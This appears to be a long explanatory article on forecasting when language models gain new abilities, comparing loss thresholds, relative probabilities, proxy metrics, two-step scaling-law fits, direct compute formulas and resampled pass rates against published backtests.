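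The loss threshold has some forecasting value because models of different sizes fell on the same curve. Once one model has crossed the threshold, a developer can estimate when others trained on the same data will. But a developer could not have predicted the threshold of 2.2 from results before the first crossing, and Du and colleagues did not try to. They also note that losses are not directly comparable between models with different training text or tokenizers.

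### Two probabilities for the same answer

Much of the disagreement arises because "the probability of the right answer" can mean two different quantities. The raw probability is the one the model gives to the answer's text out of everything it might have written. The relative probability is the answer's share of the total probability on the listed options. In this invented example, four models of increasing size answer a question with four options.

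| Model | Raw probability of right option | Raw probability of each wrong option | Raw log-probability | Relative probability | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.001 | 0.001 | −6.9 | 25% | 0.75 |
| B | 0.01 | 0.01 | −4.6 | 25% | 0.75 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.10 | −2.3 | 25% | 0.75 |
| D | 0.20 | 0.10 | −1.6 | 40% | 0.48 |

From A to C, the raw log-probability improves steadily as the models learn what an answer to this kind of question looks like. Only D gets better at identifying the right option, so the relative probability and Brier score stay at their guessing values for the first three models. A forecaster who had only those three would see a clear trend in the raw log-probability and none in the other two measures.

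The pattern also appears in real models. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) tracked individual questions from a dozen multiple-choice benchmarks across five model families. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the raw log-probability of the right answer had a correlation with compute above 0.75 on about 90% of questions. Converting it to a relative probability cut that share to 40%. The share stayed almost the same with the Brier score and was lower still with accuracy.

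The relative probability of the right answer is hard to predict because it also depends on the wrong options, whose probabilities fluctuate with scale in ways that can't be inferred from the right answer's trend. The 2024 result also qualifies the 2023 paper, by some of the same researchers, in which jumps seemed to disappear under the Brier score. A smooth metric does not restore predictability if the wrong options have already disturbed the quantity it is computed from. These results are correlations across models already measured, the largest with only 13 billion parameters, so they do not show how well anyone could have extrapolated.

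Xia and colleagues saw the same separation between right and wrong options in OPT, Meta's family of open models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters. They tested training checkpoints on 74 BIG-Bench multiple-choice tasks and measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. Larger models gave lower perplexity to both right and wrong options. On six tasks with a breakthrough pattern, accuracy began to rise sharply when perplexity on general text dropped below 8, and the perplexity gap between right and wrong options began to widen at the same point.

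In what amounts to a control, researchers replaced between 20% and 100% of the tokens in ordinary text with random ones. Larger models still gave the corrupted text lower perplexity, even when every token was random. One likely reason is that larger models are better at adapting to whatever text precedes the token they are predicting. A falling loss on the right answer is therefore weak evidence of an ability unless it falls faster than the loss on other text.

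Task format affects how much the raw probability of the correct answer can differ from its probability relative to the listed wrong options. When the answer is a phrase or a number, a model can gain a lot of raw probability by learning the style, length and vocabulary of typical answers. There is little of this to learn on MMLU, where the answer is a single letter from A to D, and once the model has learned it, the two probabilities are nearly the same. Arithmetic has no listed wrong options, and the raw probability directly determines how often the model writes the right sum.

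Prompt format does not fully explain these results. Du and colleagues point out that RACE, a reading-comprehension test with a prompt much like MMLU's, improved from the beginning. They suggest that the difference is due to difficulty, since MMLU requires outside knowledge while RACE supplies the article that contains the answer.

Both sides of the debate cite the same curves. Xia and colleagues observed that their breakthrough tasks improved gradually from checkpoint to checkpoint, and took this as support for the view that finer measurement removes the jumps. Du and colleagues cite the late divergence between the probabilities of right and wrong options as evidence that jumps are real. Both observations can hold, because accuracy can climb gradually once it starts without any earlier signal in the relative probability. The late divergence matters more for early warning.

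### Scoring models on worked solutions

*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, from May 2026, tests whether a model's predictions along an expert's worked solution are more informative than its loss on general text. The tester gives the model the solution and compares the model's prediction at each position with the token the expert wrote. A worked solution may provide thousands of tokens to measure, compared with only a few in a final answer, and the measurement can be useful even when the model is far from solving the problem.

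The researchers computed ten statistics at each token, such as its log-probability, its rank among the model's predictions and whether it was in the top five. They averaged each statistic in eight ways, some of which give more weight to rare tokens or to places where the model's predictions are uncertain. This produced 80 proxies. The "expert" solutions in the main test came from three open-weight language models, and the researchers kept all of them, including those with wrong final answers.

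They used the proxies to rank 18 reasoning models of 0.6 to 70 billion parameters on six hard benchmarks in mathematics, science, programming and professional knowledge. They chose or trained each ranking rule on four benchmarks and scored it on the other two, repeating this for all 15 possible splits. The score is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated.

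| Ranking rule | Mean rank correlation |
|---|---|
| rBridge | 0.33 |
| Cross-entropy on general web text | 0.36 |
| One proxy, chosen on the other benchmarks | 0.54 |
| Three proxies combined | 0.78 |
| All 80 proxies, combined by a trained ranker | 0.81 |

By a rough conversion that assumes normally distributed scores, a correlation of 0.81 corresponds to ranking about 81% of model pairs correctly, compared with 62% for a correlation of 0.36. But the comparison changes two things at once, because the baseline uses different text from the proxies and the winning rule also learned from benchmark scores how to combine them. Switching from general text to a single proxy on expert solutions accounts for less than half of the improvement. The rule was also trained on other benchmark scores from 60% of the models, so only the tasks were entirely new.

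A second experiment comes closer to a retrospective test, because it uses small models to predict an ordering among larger ones. The researchers ranked 25 collections of training text by how well a 1-billion-parameter model would perform after training on each. Using models of only a few million parameters and about a hundred-thousandth of the larger model's compute, their best proxy put more than 85% of pairs in the right order. Matching that accuracy with the small models' benchmark scores took more than a tenth of the larger model's compute. The researchers picked the best of 80 proxies after seeing the results, so a developer choosing one in advance should expect somewhat lower accuracy.

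In the third experiment, the researchers forecast actual scores within one training run. They fitted curves to checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B, an open model, up to step 80,000 and predicted its accuracy at step 1.4 million, about 18 times as far into training. The typical error over ten multiple-choice benchmarks was 2.4 percentage points with the proxies, 5.9 with cross-entropy on web text and 5.5 with training steps alone. But the proxies were the most accurate on only five of the ten. On OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, the proxy-based forecast was off by 6.9 points, while the one based on training steps was almost exact.

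Those ten benchmarks are much easier than the six in the ranking test. For those six, the researchers extrapolated the proxies to about four times the training steps, with an average error of 3% of each proxy's range. They did not take the next step of forecasting accuracy, so they did not predict a capability jump.

### Why ranking is easier than dating a crossing

A ranking compares models at one moment. The proxy only has to be higher for better models, by any amount. Squaring a positive proxy, taking its logarithm, or adding the same error to every model's value leaves the rank correlation unchanged.

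To predict when models will reach a usable level of an ability, a forecaster also needs to know how fast the proxy improves with compute and what proxy value corresponds to that level, and needs some reason to think that neither will change at larger scale. Suppose a model's loss on expert solutions is 1.0 and falls by 10% with every doubling of compute. Reaching the usable level would take about 29 times as much compute if it corresponds to a loss of 0.6, and about 96 times as much if it corresponds to 0.5. The models rank identically in both cases, but the forecasts differ more than threefold, before counting any error in the slope or in converting the loss to a score.

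The correlation of 0.81 also depends on the mix of models. Rank correlation is easiest to achieve when the models differ widely in ability, and several of the 18 could already solve many of the problems. A forecaster watching for a jump has only models that fail, so their scores give no ranking to check the proxy against. The correlation is a good reason to try the proxy on such models, but it does not show when a jump will happen.

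### Judging a trend from the older models alone

A forecaster who has only models from before the jump can still rule out many misleading trends. On a multiple-choice task, the forecaster can plot the relative probability of the right option, or the gap in log-probability between right and wrong options, and mark the value that guessing would give. For relative probability, that value is 1/k with k options. For the Brier score, it is 0.75 with four options. When models score worse than guessing, improvement towards the guessing value is hedging, meaning that they spread probability more evenly across the options. If every model is still at the guessing value, there is no trend to extrapolate. This is not evidence that the ability is far away, because results on MMLU stayed at the guessing value until just before they improved.

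Questions with written answers don't come with wrong options, so the tester has to make some, for example by pairing each question with the right answer to a different question of the same type, or with an answer that contains a plausible mistake. If the log-probability of these decoys rises as fast as that of the real answers, the models are learning the format. If the log-probability of the real answers rises faster while exact match is still zero, the proxy is measuring something specific to the task.

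The average log-probability can also rise because of large gains on a few questions that the model still gets wrong. Suppose the probability of the right answer rises from one in a million to one in a thousand on 10 of 100 questions, and the rest stay the same. The average log-probability goes up by about 0.69, as it would if the probability had doubled on every question, but the model still almost never answers those 10 correctly. Plotting the share of questions that improved, or plotting easy and hard questions separately, would show that the gain was concentrated in a few questions. The tester should also compare models question by question and check that the difference is larger than the scatter between neighbouring checkpoints.

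If the trend passes these checks, the forecaster can run a hold-out test on the largest one or two of the older models, and the trend is worth extrapolating if it passes that too. If the errors all fall on the same side, the curve is bending, as it did on LaMDA's written tasks, and a straight extrapolation will probably put the crossing too late or too early.

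## Turning a log-probability trend into a predicted score

Forecasters usually turn a log-probability trend into a predicted score in two steps, using one curve to predict a larger model's loss and another to convert that loss into accuracy. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, tested this method on eight multiple-choice benchmarks and published both curves for each.

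### The loss curve and the conversion curve

Their proxy is the task loss, which is the negative log-probability of the right answer's text, divided by the answer's length in bytes. Dividing by bytes instead of tokens makes models with different tokenizers easier to compare. The loss curve is

L(N, D) = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The forecaster fits the other five values separately for each task. The first term shrinks as the model grows and the second as it sees more text, while E stays constant. Developers often train a small model on far more text than is efficient, because small models are cheaper to run, and a curve in compute alone can't tell such a model from a larger one with less training.

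The conversion curve is S-shaped:

accuracy(L) = b + a / (1 + exp(−k(L − L₀)))

k sets the steepness of the curve, and L₀ is the loss at its midpoint. For MMLU, the fitted values were a = −0.74, b = 1.00, k = 4.83 and L₀ = 0.62. At high losses the curve flattens at 26%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

| Task loss on MMLU | Accuracy on the fitted curve |
|---|---|
| 1.2 | 30% |
| 1.0 | 36% |
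| 0.8 | 48% |
| 0.7 | 56% |

To fit this curve, the forecaster needs some small models whose accuracy has already begun to rise. If all of them are on the flat part of the curve, many combinations of k and L₀ fit equally well. Bhagia and colleagues added an artificial data point with zero loss and 100% accuracy, which fixes the top of the curve but doesn't show where the rise begins.

### From 1.3 billion parameters to 13 billion

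The ladder had 16 models in four sizes, from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, with each size trained on four different amounts of text. The targets were two OLMo 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, trained on the same data mix. Training the whole ladder took 5.2 × 10²¹ FLOPs, or 3.2% of the smaller target's compute and 1.3% of the larger one's. The largest ladder model used about 2 × 10²¹ FLOPs, so the forecasts extrapolated to roughly 80 and 200 times that compute.

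Bhagia and colleagues fitted the loss curve to the final losses of the 16 models and the conversion curve to about 1,400 checkpoints saved while training those models. To measure accuracy, they presented each option as a continuation of the question and counted the one with the lowest loss per byte as the model's answer. The table gives accuracy as a percentage.

| Benchmark | 7B predicted | 7B actual | 13B predicted | 13B actual |
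|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 48.4 | 49.0 | 51.3 | 51.6 |
| HellaSwag (continuing a description) | 82.5 | 81.3 | 85.3 | 83.2 |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 81.2 | 82.0 | 82.1 | 83.0 |
| Social IQa (social situations) | 58.7 | 59.9 | 59.9 | 61.6 |
| CommonsenseQA (general knowledge) | 75.7 | 72.6 | 77.6 | 74.1 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 44.2 | 49.4 | 44.9 | 48.6 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 76.6 | 84.6 | 77.2 | 87.2 |
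| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 51.5 | 61.9 | 52.7 | 63.8 |

The average forecast error was 3.8 percentage points for the 7-billion-parameter model and 4.2 for the 13-billion-parameter one. Forecasts for the first four benchmarks were within about 2 points of the actual scores, while errors on the other four averaged 6.9 points. The largest errors were on the two ARC sets, where the forecasts were 8 to 11 points too low.

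A forecast of no change would have done much worse than the two-step forecast. Judging from the noise figures Bhagia and colleagues publish, their largest ladder model scored about 36% on MMLU and 40% on ARC-Challenge. Using its scores as the forecast for the 13-billion-parameter model would have given an average error of roughly 14 points. Even on ARC-Challenge, the two-step forecast predicted about half of the rise.

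None of the eight benchmarks was still at chance at the cut-off, so the study did not test whether a jump could be forecast. Bhagia and colleagues also left out two benchmarks, BoolQ and Winogrande, because the ladder's scores on them did not rise steadily with scale. That rule is fair, since a forecaster could have applied it without seeing the targets, but it means the average errors cover only tasks on which the ladder's scores rose steadily.

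### How an error in the loss reaches the score

A small error in predicted loss changes predicted accuracy by that error multiplied by the slope of the conversion curve at that point. The slope is steepest at L₀, where it equals a quarter of k times the curve's height. On the published curves, overestimating the 13-billion-parameter model's loss by 5% would lower predicted accuracy by about 1 percentage point on CommonsenseQA, 3 on MMLU and 5 on HellaSwag.

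A small error in forecast loss distorts the predicted score most when the jump is sharp, because the curve that converts loss to score is steep. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a score climbs from 0 to 100%, a model has just reached 50%, and the forecast loss was 0.02 too high. The predicted score would have been 45% with a steepness of k = 10, but 12% with k = 100.

A steeper curve does not increase the error in the crossing point. If the loss falls by 0.03 with each doubling of compute, overestimating the loss by 0.02 puts the predicted crossing at about 1.6 times the correct compute on either curve. A forecast of a sharp jump can therefore predict the score poorly and still give useful warning, if the forecaster knows L₀. An error in L₀ shifts the predicted crossing just as an error in the loss does.

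Errors in the two curves can add up or cancel. Bhagia and colleagues report how accurate the conversion curve was when they gave it the target's true loss, which makes it possible to split the total error, in percentage points, for the 13-billion-parameter model:

| Benchmark | From the loss curve | From the conversion curve | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | −7.6 | −3.5 | −11.1 |
| ARC-Easy | −4.8 | −5.2 | −10.0 |
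| OpenBookQA | −0.8 | −2.9 | −3.7 |
| Social IQa | −3.5 | +1.8 | −1.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | +5.9 | −2.4 | +3.5 |

On the ARC sets, the errors in both curves made the forecast too low. The Social IQa forecast looks successful partly because its two errors had opposite signs. The loss curve for CommonsenseQA was the least accurate, predicting a loss 18.5% too low, but the final score was off by only 3.5 points because the conversion curve had a gentle slope and its error partly offset the first. A small final error is therefore weak evidence that either curve was right.

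Bhagia and colleagues looked for a way to tell in advance which forecasts would fail. Noise in the task loss was a reason for caution, but it did not reliably identify the bad forecasts. They measured how much the loss fluctuated over the last ten checkpoints of the largest ladder model, and compared this with the conversion curve's error on ten benchmarks, including the two they had excluded. The correlation was 0.82 for the 7-billion-parameter target, but it depends heavily on Winogrande, which had the noisiest loss and by far the largest conversion error. Without Winogrande, the correlation in their published figures falls to about 0.33. Across all ten benchmarks, the correlation between noise and the error of the complete forecast is about 0.32.

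The distance of the extrapolation had a clearer effect on MMLU, where cutting the ladder to about 0.1% of the 7-billion-parameter model's compute raised the relative error from 1.3% to about 12%. Adding larger models to the ladder generally helped more than training the small ones for longer.

Poorly tuned small models also cause errors in the loss curve. *Small-Scale Experiments* fitted loss curves to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them at 268 million. No trend was visible when only four combinations of training settings were tried at each scale, and an accurate curve required 256 combinations. Small models are more sensitive to these settings than large ones, so careless tuning tends to raise their losses most. The fitted curve would then be too steep, and the forecaster would predict that the ability appears too early.

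### Wrong options can break the conversion

The task loss measures only the right answer, but multiple-choice accuracy depends on whether the right answer beats every wrong one. In this invented question, the first wrong option is a common misconception, and three models of increasing size give the options these probabilities:

| Model | Right option | Misconception | Other wrong options | Loss on right option | Right option's share of the four | Accuracy |
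|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.03, 0.03 | 3.2 | 27% | 0 |
| Medium | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.05, 0.04 | 2.3 | 31% | 0 |
| Large | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.06, 0.05 | 1.4 | 36% | 0 |

The right option's probability rises more than sixfold, and its share of the four options' total probability also rises. Accuracy stays at zero because the misconception gains slightly more. If the large model had given the misconception a probability of 0.24 instead of 0.34, it would have answered correctly with the same loss on the right answer.

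If the right option's probability exceeds one half, no other option can be more probable. Models rarely assign longer answers a probability close to that. At a loss of 0.7 bits per byte, a 42-character answer has a probability of about one in 700 million, so whether the model picks it depends entirely on how improbable the other options are.

One such question does not ruin a forecast for a whole benchmark, because the conversion curve averages over thousands of questions. The curve works as long as the probabilities of right and wrong options keep the same relationship at larger scale. They may not, since Schaeffer and colleagues found in 2024 that the probabilities of wrong options fluctuate. A forecaster might therefore prefer a proxy that includes all the options.

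Bhagia and colleagues tried replacing the loss on the right answer with a cross-entropy over all the options. The average relative error in converting loss to accuracy fell from 3.6% to 2.75%. But the complete forecasts got worse, because the new loss was harder to extrapolate on some benchmarks and accuracy was extremely sensitive to it. On PIQA, which has two options, accuracy rose from chance to 83% as this loss fell only from 0.69 to 0.65. On ARC-Challenge, a 4.7% error in the loss became a 19.5% error in accuracy for the larger target model.

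They also tried using the loss on general web text, and fitting a single curve that predicts accuracy directly from model size and training tokens. The averages below cover all eight benchmarks.

| Quantity between scale and accuracy | Average relative error, 7B | Average relative error, 13B | MMLU error, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on the right answer | 5.9% | 6.1% | 0.7% |
| Loss over all the options | 8.2% | 7.9% | 20.2% |
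| Loss on general web text | 3.0% | 5.4% | 5.0% |
| None (a single curve) | 6.8% | 7.1% | 7.1% |

Loss on general web text had the lowest average error for both targets, mainly because it did far better on the ARC sets. Bhagia and colleagues preferred the loss on the right answer because it worked best on MMLU, the benchmark they cared about most. They knew it worked best there only from the targets' actual scores, so a forecaster choosing a loss beforehand could not have counted on an MMLU error below 1 point.

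Averaging the loss into one number may discard useful information about how the losses on individual tokens change. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces the fixed formulas with a neural network that predicts later accuracy from these token losses and the accuracy seen so far. Past accuracy would help little, however, while every model still scores at chance.

### Predicting accuracy straight from compute

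Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, argue that forecasters can often skip the proxy. Their main formula has only two fitted values:

−log(Q) = A/C^α

where C is training compute and Q is accuracy, rescaled on multiple-choice tasks so that guessing scores zero. OpenAI used the same form for GPT-4. For models with 20 training tokens per parameter, Krajewski and colleagues fitted it to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs and predicted runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute.

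The average error on 12 benchmarks was 2.0 percentage points. GSM8K was the worst, at 5.6 points, and HellaSwag was off by 3.0. They then compared the formula with two-step forecasts from the same runs, using the loss on the right answer as the proxy:

| Method | Average error in points | Average relative error |
|---|---|---|
| Direct formula | 1.5 | 2.0% |
| Two steps, straight-line conversion | 4.4 | 6.7% |
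| Two steps, S-shaped conversion | 4.7 | 6.4% |

The direct formula's average relative error is 2.0% in this comparison and 4.7% in the breakdown by benchmark, both lower than the error of the two-step forecasts. Krajewski and colleagues attribute the two-step method's larger error to errors that compound from one step to the next. The conversion curves may also contribute, since the two-step method fitted the smaller runs less closely on average too.

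This seems to contradict Bhagia and colleagues, whose single curve did worse than their two-step method on four of eight benchmarks. But their single curve had seven fitted values and only 16 data points, and on CommonsenseQA the fit failed altogether. They also extrapolated 80-fold to 200-fold instead of 6.7-fold. The two results are consistent if accuracy is the better predictor over short distances once it is clearly rising. Neither study shows which method is better over a longer range when each uses a well-chosen formula.

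The finding is harder to reconcile with that of Lourie and colleagues, who judged only 39% of 46 tasks to scale predictably. If 39% of all tasks scaled predictably, the chance that 12 randomly chosen tasks would all do so would be about one in 80,000. But Krajewski and colleagues used popular benchmarks rather than a random sample, and a single training recipe. They also warn that composite tasks like those in BIG-Bench can still produce steps or reversals. Lourie and colleagues' count included tasks on which performance jumped or got worse.

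The choice of runs to fit also matters. Krajewski and colleagues used only runs that scored at least 5 points above guessing, because lower scores were too noisy. Scores on every benchmark had therefore risen above guessing before the cut-off, and the forecast continued a rise that was already visible. They report that extrapolation becomes reliable only above a certain amount of compute. That amount differs between tasks and is one of the main unknowns when forecasting an ability that has not yet appeared.

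Training data can change scores substantially. Models trained on C4, a collection of ordinary web text, stayed at chance on mathematics and programming. The study's main training mix included code and mathematical reasoning, and its held-out runs scored about 58% on GSM8K, an estimate obtained by dividing the absolute error by the relative error.

### When every small model is at chance

The same MMLU questions can give a smooth trend or a jump, depending on the prompt format. When the prompt listed the answer options and asked for a letter, every model in Bhagia and colleagues' ladder scored at chance. The scores showed no rise to fit, so the researchers had to take the conversion curve from earlier checkpoints of the target models.

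Letter-choice accuracy on all the benchmarks rose rapidly around step 70,000 for the 7-billion-parameter model and step 20,000 for the 13-billion one. By the usual estimate of six FLOPs per parameter per token, both rises came at about 1.2 or 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs. That is only six or seven times the compute of the largest ladder model, whose letter-choice scores showed no sign of the change.

No single S-shaped curve fitted the whole rise, so Bhagia and colleagues used only checkpoints from after it, up to about half of the smaller model's training and a quarter of the larger one's. They predicted final MMLU accuracy to within 0.3 and 0.4 points, but this did not test whether they could have predicted the rise itself.

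The Delphi ladder, which Will Held and the Marin community released in 2026, is a harder test. Its models range from 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOPs. According to the model card for *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, accuracy is near chance below about 10²¹ FLOPs even while the underlying probabilities improve smoothly. The forecasters extrapolated from the small models, using the log-probabilities of the options for multiple-choice tasks and the loss per byte for written answers. They then used a pool of outside models to get the curve that converts these measures into scores.

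Marin registered its forecast of the largest model's final training loss in advance. The forecast came within 0.2% and used 300 times less compute than the training run. This is a strong result for the loss curve, but it doesn't show how accurately the method predicts test scores. Marin also used the two-step method to forecast scores on MMLU, HumanEval (a set of programming problems) and GSM8K, and the card gives no error for any of the three. The 0.2% error doesn't carry over to these forecasts, because converting to a test score with a curve from other models adds error.

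Forecasts from accuracy alone were too low on GSM8K, though van Adrichem and colleagues got much closer on the same ladder by giving the models hints. They report that models below 10²² FLOPs scored only 0.5% to 2%, while the 10²³ model scored 25.9%. An S-shaped curve fitted to the accuracy of models up to 10²⁰ FLOPs predicted a score 13 points too low, and including models up to 10²² FLOPs reduced the error only to 12 points. The two-step method was designed for this situation, so its error on GSM8K would be especially useful to know.

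Even the loss forecast may not always be that accurate. *Meta Models* tested Marin's official loss curve against 14 later measurements from another large run, which crashed in September 2026 when it was less than 15% complete. The average error was 0.058, or about 2.5% of the loss. The comparison with the Delphi figure is imperfect because these measurements came early in training and the Delphi figure is for a finished model.

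Borrowing the conversion curve assumes that models with different training reach the same accuracy at the same log-probability. Bhagia and colleagues' letter-choice results cast some doubt on this. The two OLMo 2 models shared a data mix, yet each model's checkpoints needed a separate fit. A pool of models from several developers is likely to vary more. On GSM8K, a model that learned mathematics from differently written solutions might also solve more problems than the curve predicts from its loss on the reference solutions.

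A forecaster can test the assumption before the target model exists by leaving out one model family at a time and predicting its scores from the rest. The spread of the errors would give a rough interval for the new model's score. The pool must include models that can already do the task, because otherwise there is no rise in scores to fit. Borrowing from other families can therefore help a developer predict when its own models will gain an ability that others already have, but not when the first model will gain it.

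## Testing resampled pass rates against later models

A resampled pass rate needs no conversion curve, because it already measures how often an attempt succeeds. But it is hard to measure while it is still tiny. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) had small models attempt each problem up to 10,000 times. Gemma-2B, a small Google model, succeeded in 0.02% of its attempts at CodeContests, a set of competitive-programming problems, so one attempt at each problem would probably have scored zero. Over 10,000 attempts, it solved 7.1% of the problems at least once. For Pythia-160M, an even smaller model, the corresponding figures on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, were 0.27% and 57%.

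### How many attempts it takes to see a rare success

If a model succeeds at rate r, the chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − r)ⁿ. A tester who wants a 95% chance of seeing at least one success therefore needs n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − r) attempts, which is close to 3/r when r is small. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, that is about 30,000 attempts. Testing 128 problems this thoroughly would take about 3.8 million attempts.

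A tester who only wants to know whether the model can ever succeed at this kind of task can spread the attempts across many problems. If the average success rate is 1 in 10,000, 300 attempts at each of 100 problems also give about a 95% chance of at least one success. But one success is not enough to fit a trend. Measuring the rate to within about 10% takes around 100 successes, or a million attempts.

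To estimate pass@k, the tester makes n attempts at a problem, counts the c that succeed, and computes

pass@k = 1 − (n − c choose k) / (n choose k)

The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain no success. With 2 successes in 100 attempts, pass@10 is 1 − (90 × 89)/(100 × 99), or 19.1%. Putting the observed rate of 2% into the simpler formula 1 − (1 − r)ᵏ gives 18.3%, and on average this formula underestimates pass@k. The tester then averages the estimates over all the problems. The estimator works only up to k = n, and it returns zero for every k if no attempt succeeded.

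### OpenAI's coding forecast for GPT-4

OpenAI registered a forecast for GPT-4 based on models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The forecast covered 149 of HumanEval's 164 problems, leaving out the 15 hardest, which small models solved too rarely to measure. OpenAI sorted the 149 problems into six groups by how well smaller models did on them, then extrapolated a power law for the average logarithm of the pass rate in each group.

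OpenAI published the plot for the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate. It reports that its forecasts for the other groups were almost as accurate, except for the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted. It gives no numerical errors, and Berti and colleagues note that it has not disclosed its forecasting method.

OpenAI's thousandfold extrapolation is impressive, but it predicted the average logarithm of the pass rates rather than the test score. If a model solves one problem 90% of the time and another 0.1% of the time, its expected score is 45%, but the average logarithm corresponds to a pass rate of 3%. The published forecast did not address GPT-4's score on the full set, which was 67.0%.

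### PassUntil

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) ran the first openly documented test of the same idea in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*. They trained two series of models, one on code and one on a mix of code and general text. In each series, they used six models with 0.03 to 1.5 billion parameters to predict the performance of a seventh with 2.4 billion. The seventh model had 1.6 times the parameters of the largest of the six and, by the usual estimate, about 2.5 times its training compute.

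PassUntil, the measure Hu and colleagues use, makes more attempts on problems the model rarely solves. The model keeps trying a problem until it has succeeded r times, and if that takes K attempts, the estimated pass rate is r/K. They set r as low as 1 or 2 and capped attempts at 10,000 on HumanEval and 100,000 on the other tasks.

Sampling until the first success and estimating the pass rate as 1/K, where K is the number of samples drawn, gives an estimate that is too high on average. If the true rate is 1 in 1,000, the average estimate is about 7 in 1,000. The bias shrinks relative to the true rate as models improve, so it can make progress look slower than it is. Sampling until r successes, with r set to at least two, and using (r − 1)/(K − 1) removes the bias.

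Hu and colleagues made two forecasts for each task. For the first, they fitted one curve to the average pass rate. For the second, they fitted a curve to each problem and averaged the results, using the model's loss on the reference answer for problems with too few successes. In Emoji Movie, which researchers often cite as an emergent ability, the model has to name a film from a string of emojis.

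| Task (model series) | Actual | One curve for the average | One curve per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (code) | 5.99% | 6.55% | 5.99% |
| HumanEval (mixed) | 4.28% | 5.19% | 4.40% |
| Date Understanding (mixed) | 0.35% | 0.38% | 0.35% |
| Emoji Movie (mixed) | 0.26% | 0.24% | 0.31% |

The 0.05% error in the paper's abstract is the relative error on the first row, the lowest of the eight. Over the four rows, the relative error averaged about 6% with a curve per problem and 12% with a single curve. These are good forecasts, but the target pass rates were all very low (6% or less), so the experiment did not test whether PassUntil could predict when an ability becomes usable.

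Hu and colleagues also examined another group of eight tasks, which ask a model to continue deliberately odd patterns. Pass rates on five of them accelerated, so the formula fitted to small models would have underestimated the pass rates of larger ones. The researchers fitted these curves afterwards and did not try to predict them.

They also showed that a chain of steps can't explain the acceleration if each step follows their formula, because the slowest-improving step eventually determines the overall rate of improvement. They suggest instead that a model contains several ways of solving a problem, and that a faster-improving one takes over. They call their evidence for this explanation superficial. If the explanation is right, small models' pass rates may contain no sign of the method that larger models will use.

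### A longer backtest on public models

In *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) moved the cut-off step by step to test how far ahead they could forecast pass rates. They used Pythia, a public family of eight models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and tested checkpoints on 128 problems each from GSM8K and MATH. The target was the fully trained 12-billion-parameter model, whose training used 2.16 × 10²² FLOPs. They added a constant to OpenAI's formula and applied it to pass@k for the whole benchmark.

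On GSM8K, forecasts of pass@1 and pass@100 became reliable once the fit included models within about a hundredfold of the target model's compute. For pass@10,000, the models had to be within about thirtyfold. With smaller models alone, the fitted curves were unstable. The hundredfold range is much longer than PassUntil's 2.5-fold range, but a tenth of the range OpenAI reported.

"Reliable" here means an error of about 10% in the negative logarithm of the pass rate. If the true rate is 2%, a forecast with that error could be anywhere from 1.4% to 3.0%. For pass@10,000, the error in the logarithm settled only below 100%.

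The added constant is a bigger problem for predicting a jump. For single attempts it was about 2, so the fitted pass rate cannot exceed 14% with any amount of training compute. GPT-4 had scored 92% on GSM8K in 2023, though its training data included some of the benchmark's practice problems. The ceiling describes the limit that Pythia's training recipe was approaching and is little help in predicting when a model with a better recipe would become usable.

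Schaeffer and colleagues also predicted pass rates from the probability that a model gives to a reference solution. The fitted curve stayed almost the same even when they fitted it only to models with a hundred-thousandth of the target's compute. However, the final errors were similar to those of predictions made from compute, and a forecaster would first have to predict the larger model's probability.

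### Many attempts by an older model, one by a newer model

Brown and colleagues plotted the share of problems solved against the logarithm of the number of attempts, and found that models from the same family traced curves of similar shape, shifted sideways. A stronger model's single attempt therefore solved the same share of problems as some number of attempts by a weaker one. This makes pass@k look promising for forecasting across generations, but forecasting a new model's score requires knowing that number in advance.

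Their best-known result is on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real bug reports and feature requests from GitHub. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of them with one attempt each and 56% with up to 250. The best single-attempt score at the time was 43%, from a system with a different set-up for navigating and editing code. When all three models used DeepSeek's set-up, DeepSeek solved 29.6% with five attempts, while GPT-4o solved 24.0% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 26.7% with one.

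Those three models were contemporaries, so this does not test foresight. A forecaster also cannot just compare the 56% with the headline scores of newer systems, because much of their gain may come from better tools. A fair test would run a later model once on the same 300 issues in the same set-up.

FrontierMath, a set of hard, unpublished mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, allows a closer comparison. Its answers are mostly large integers or complicated expressions that a model is very unlikely to guess. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) reports on 32 runs of GPT-5 on the 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3, the easier part of the benchmark. GPT-5 solved 29% of the problems in one run and 46% in at least one of the 32 runs. Across all the runs Epoch had on file, models had solved 57% of the problems at least once. Epoch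 proposed checking whether later gains came from those problems or from ones no model had yet solved.

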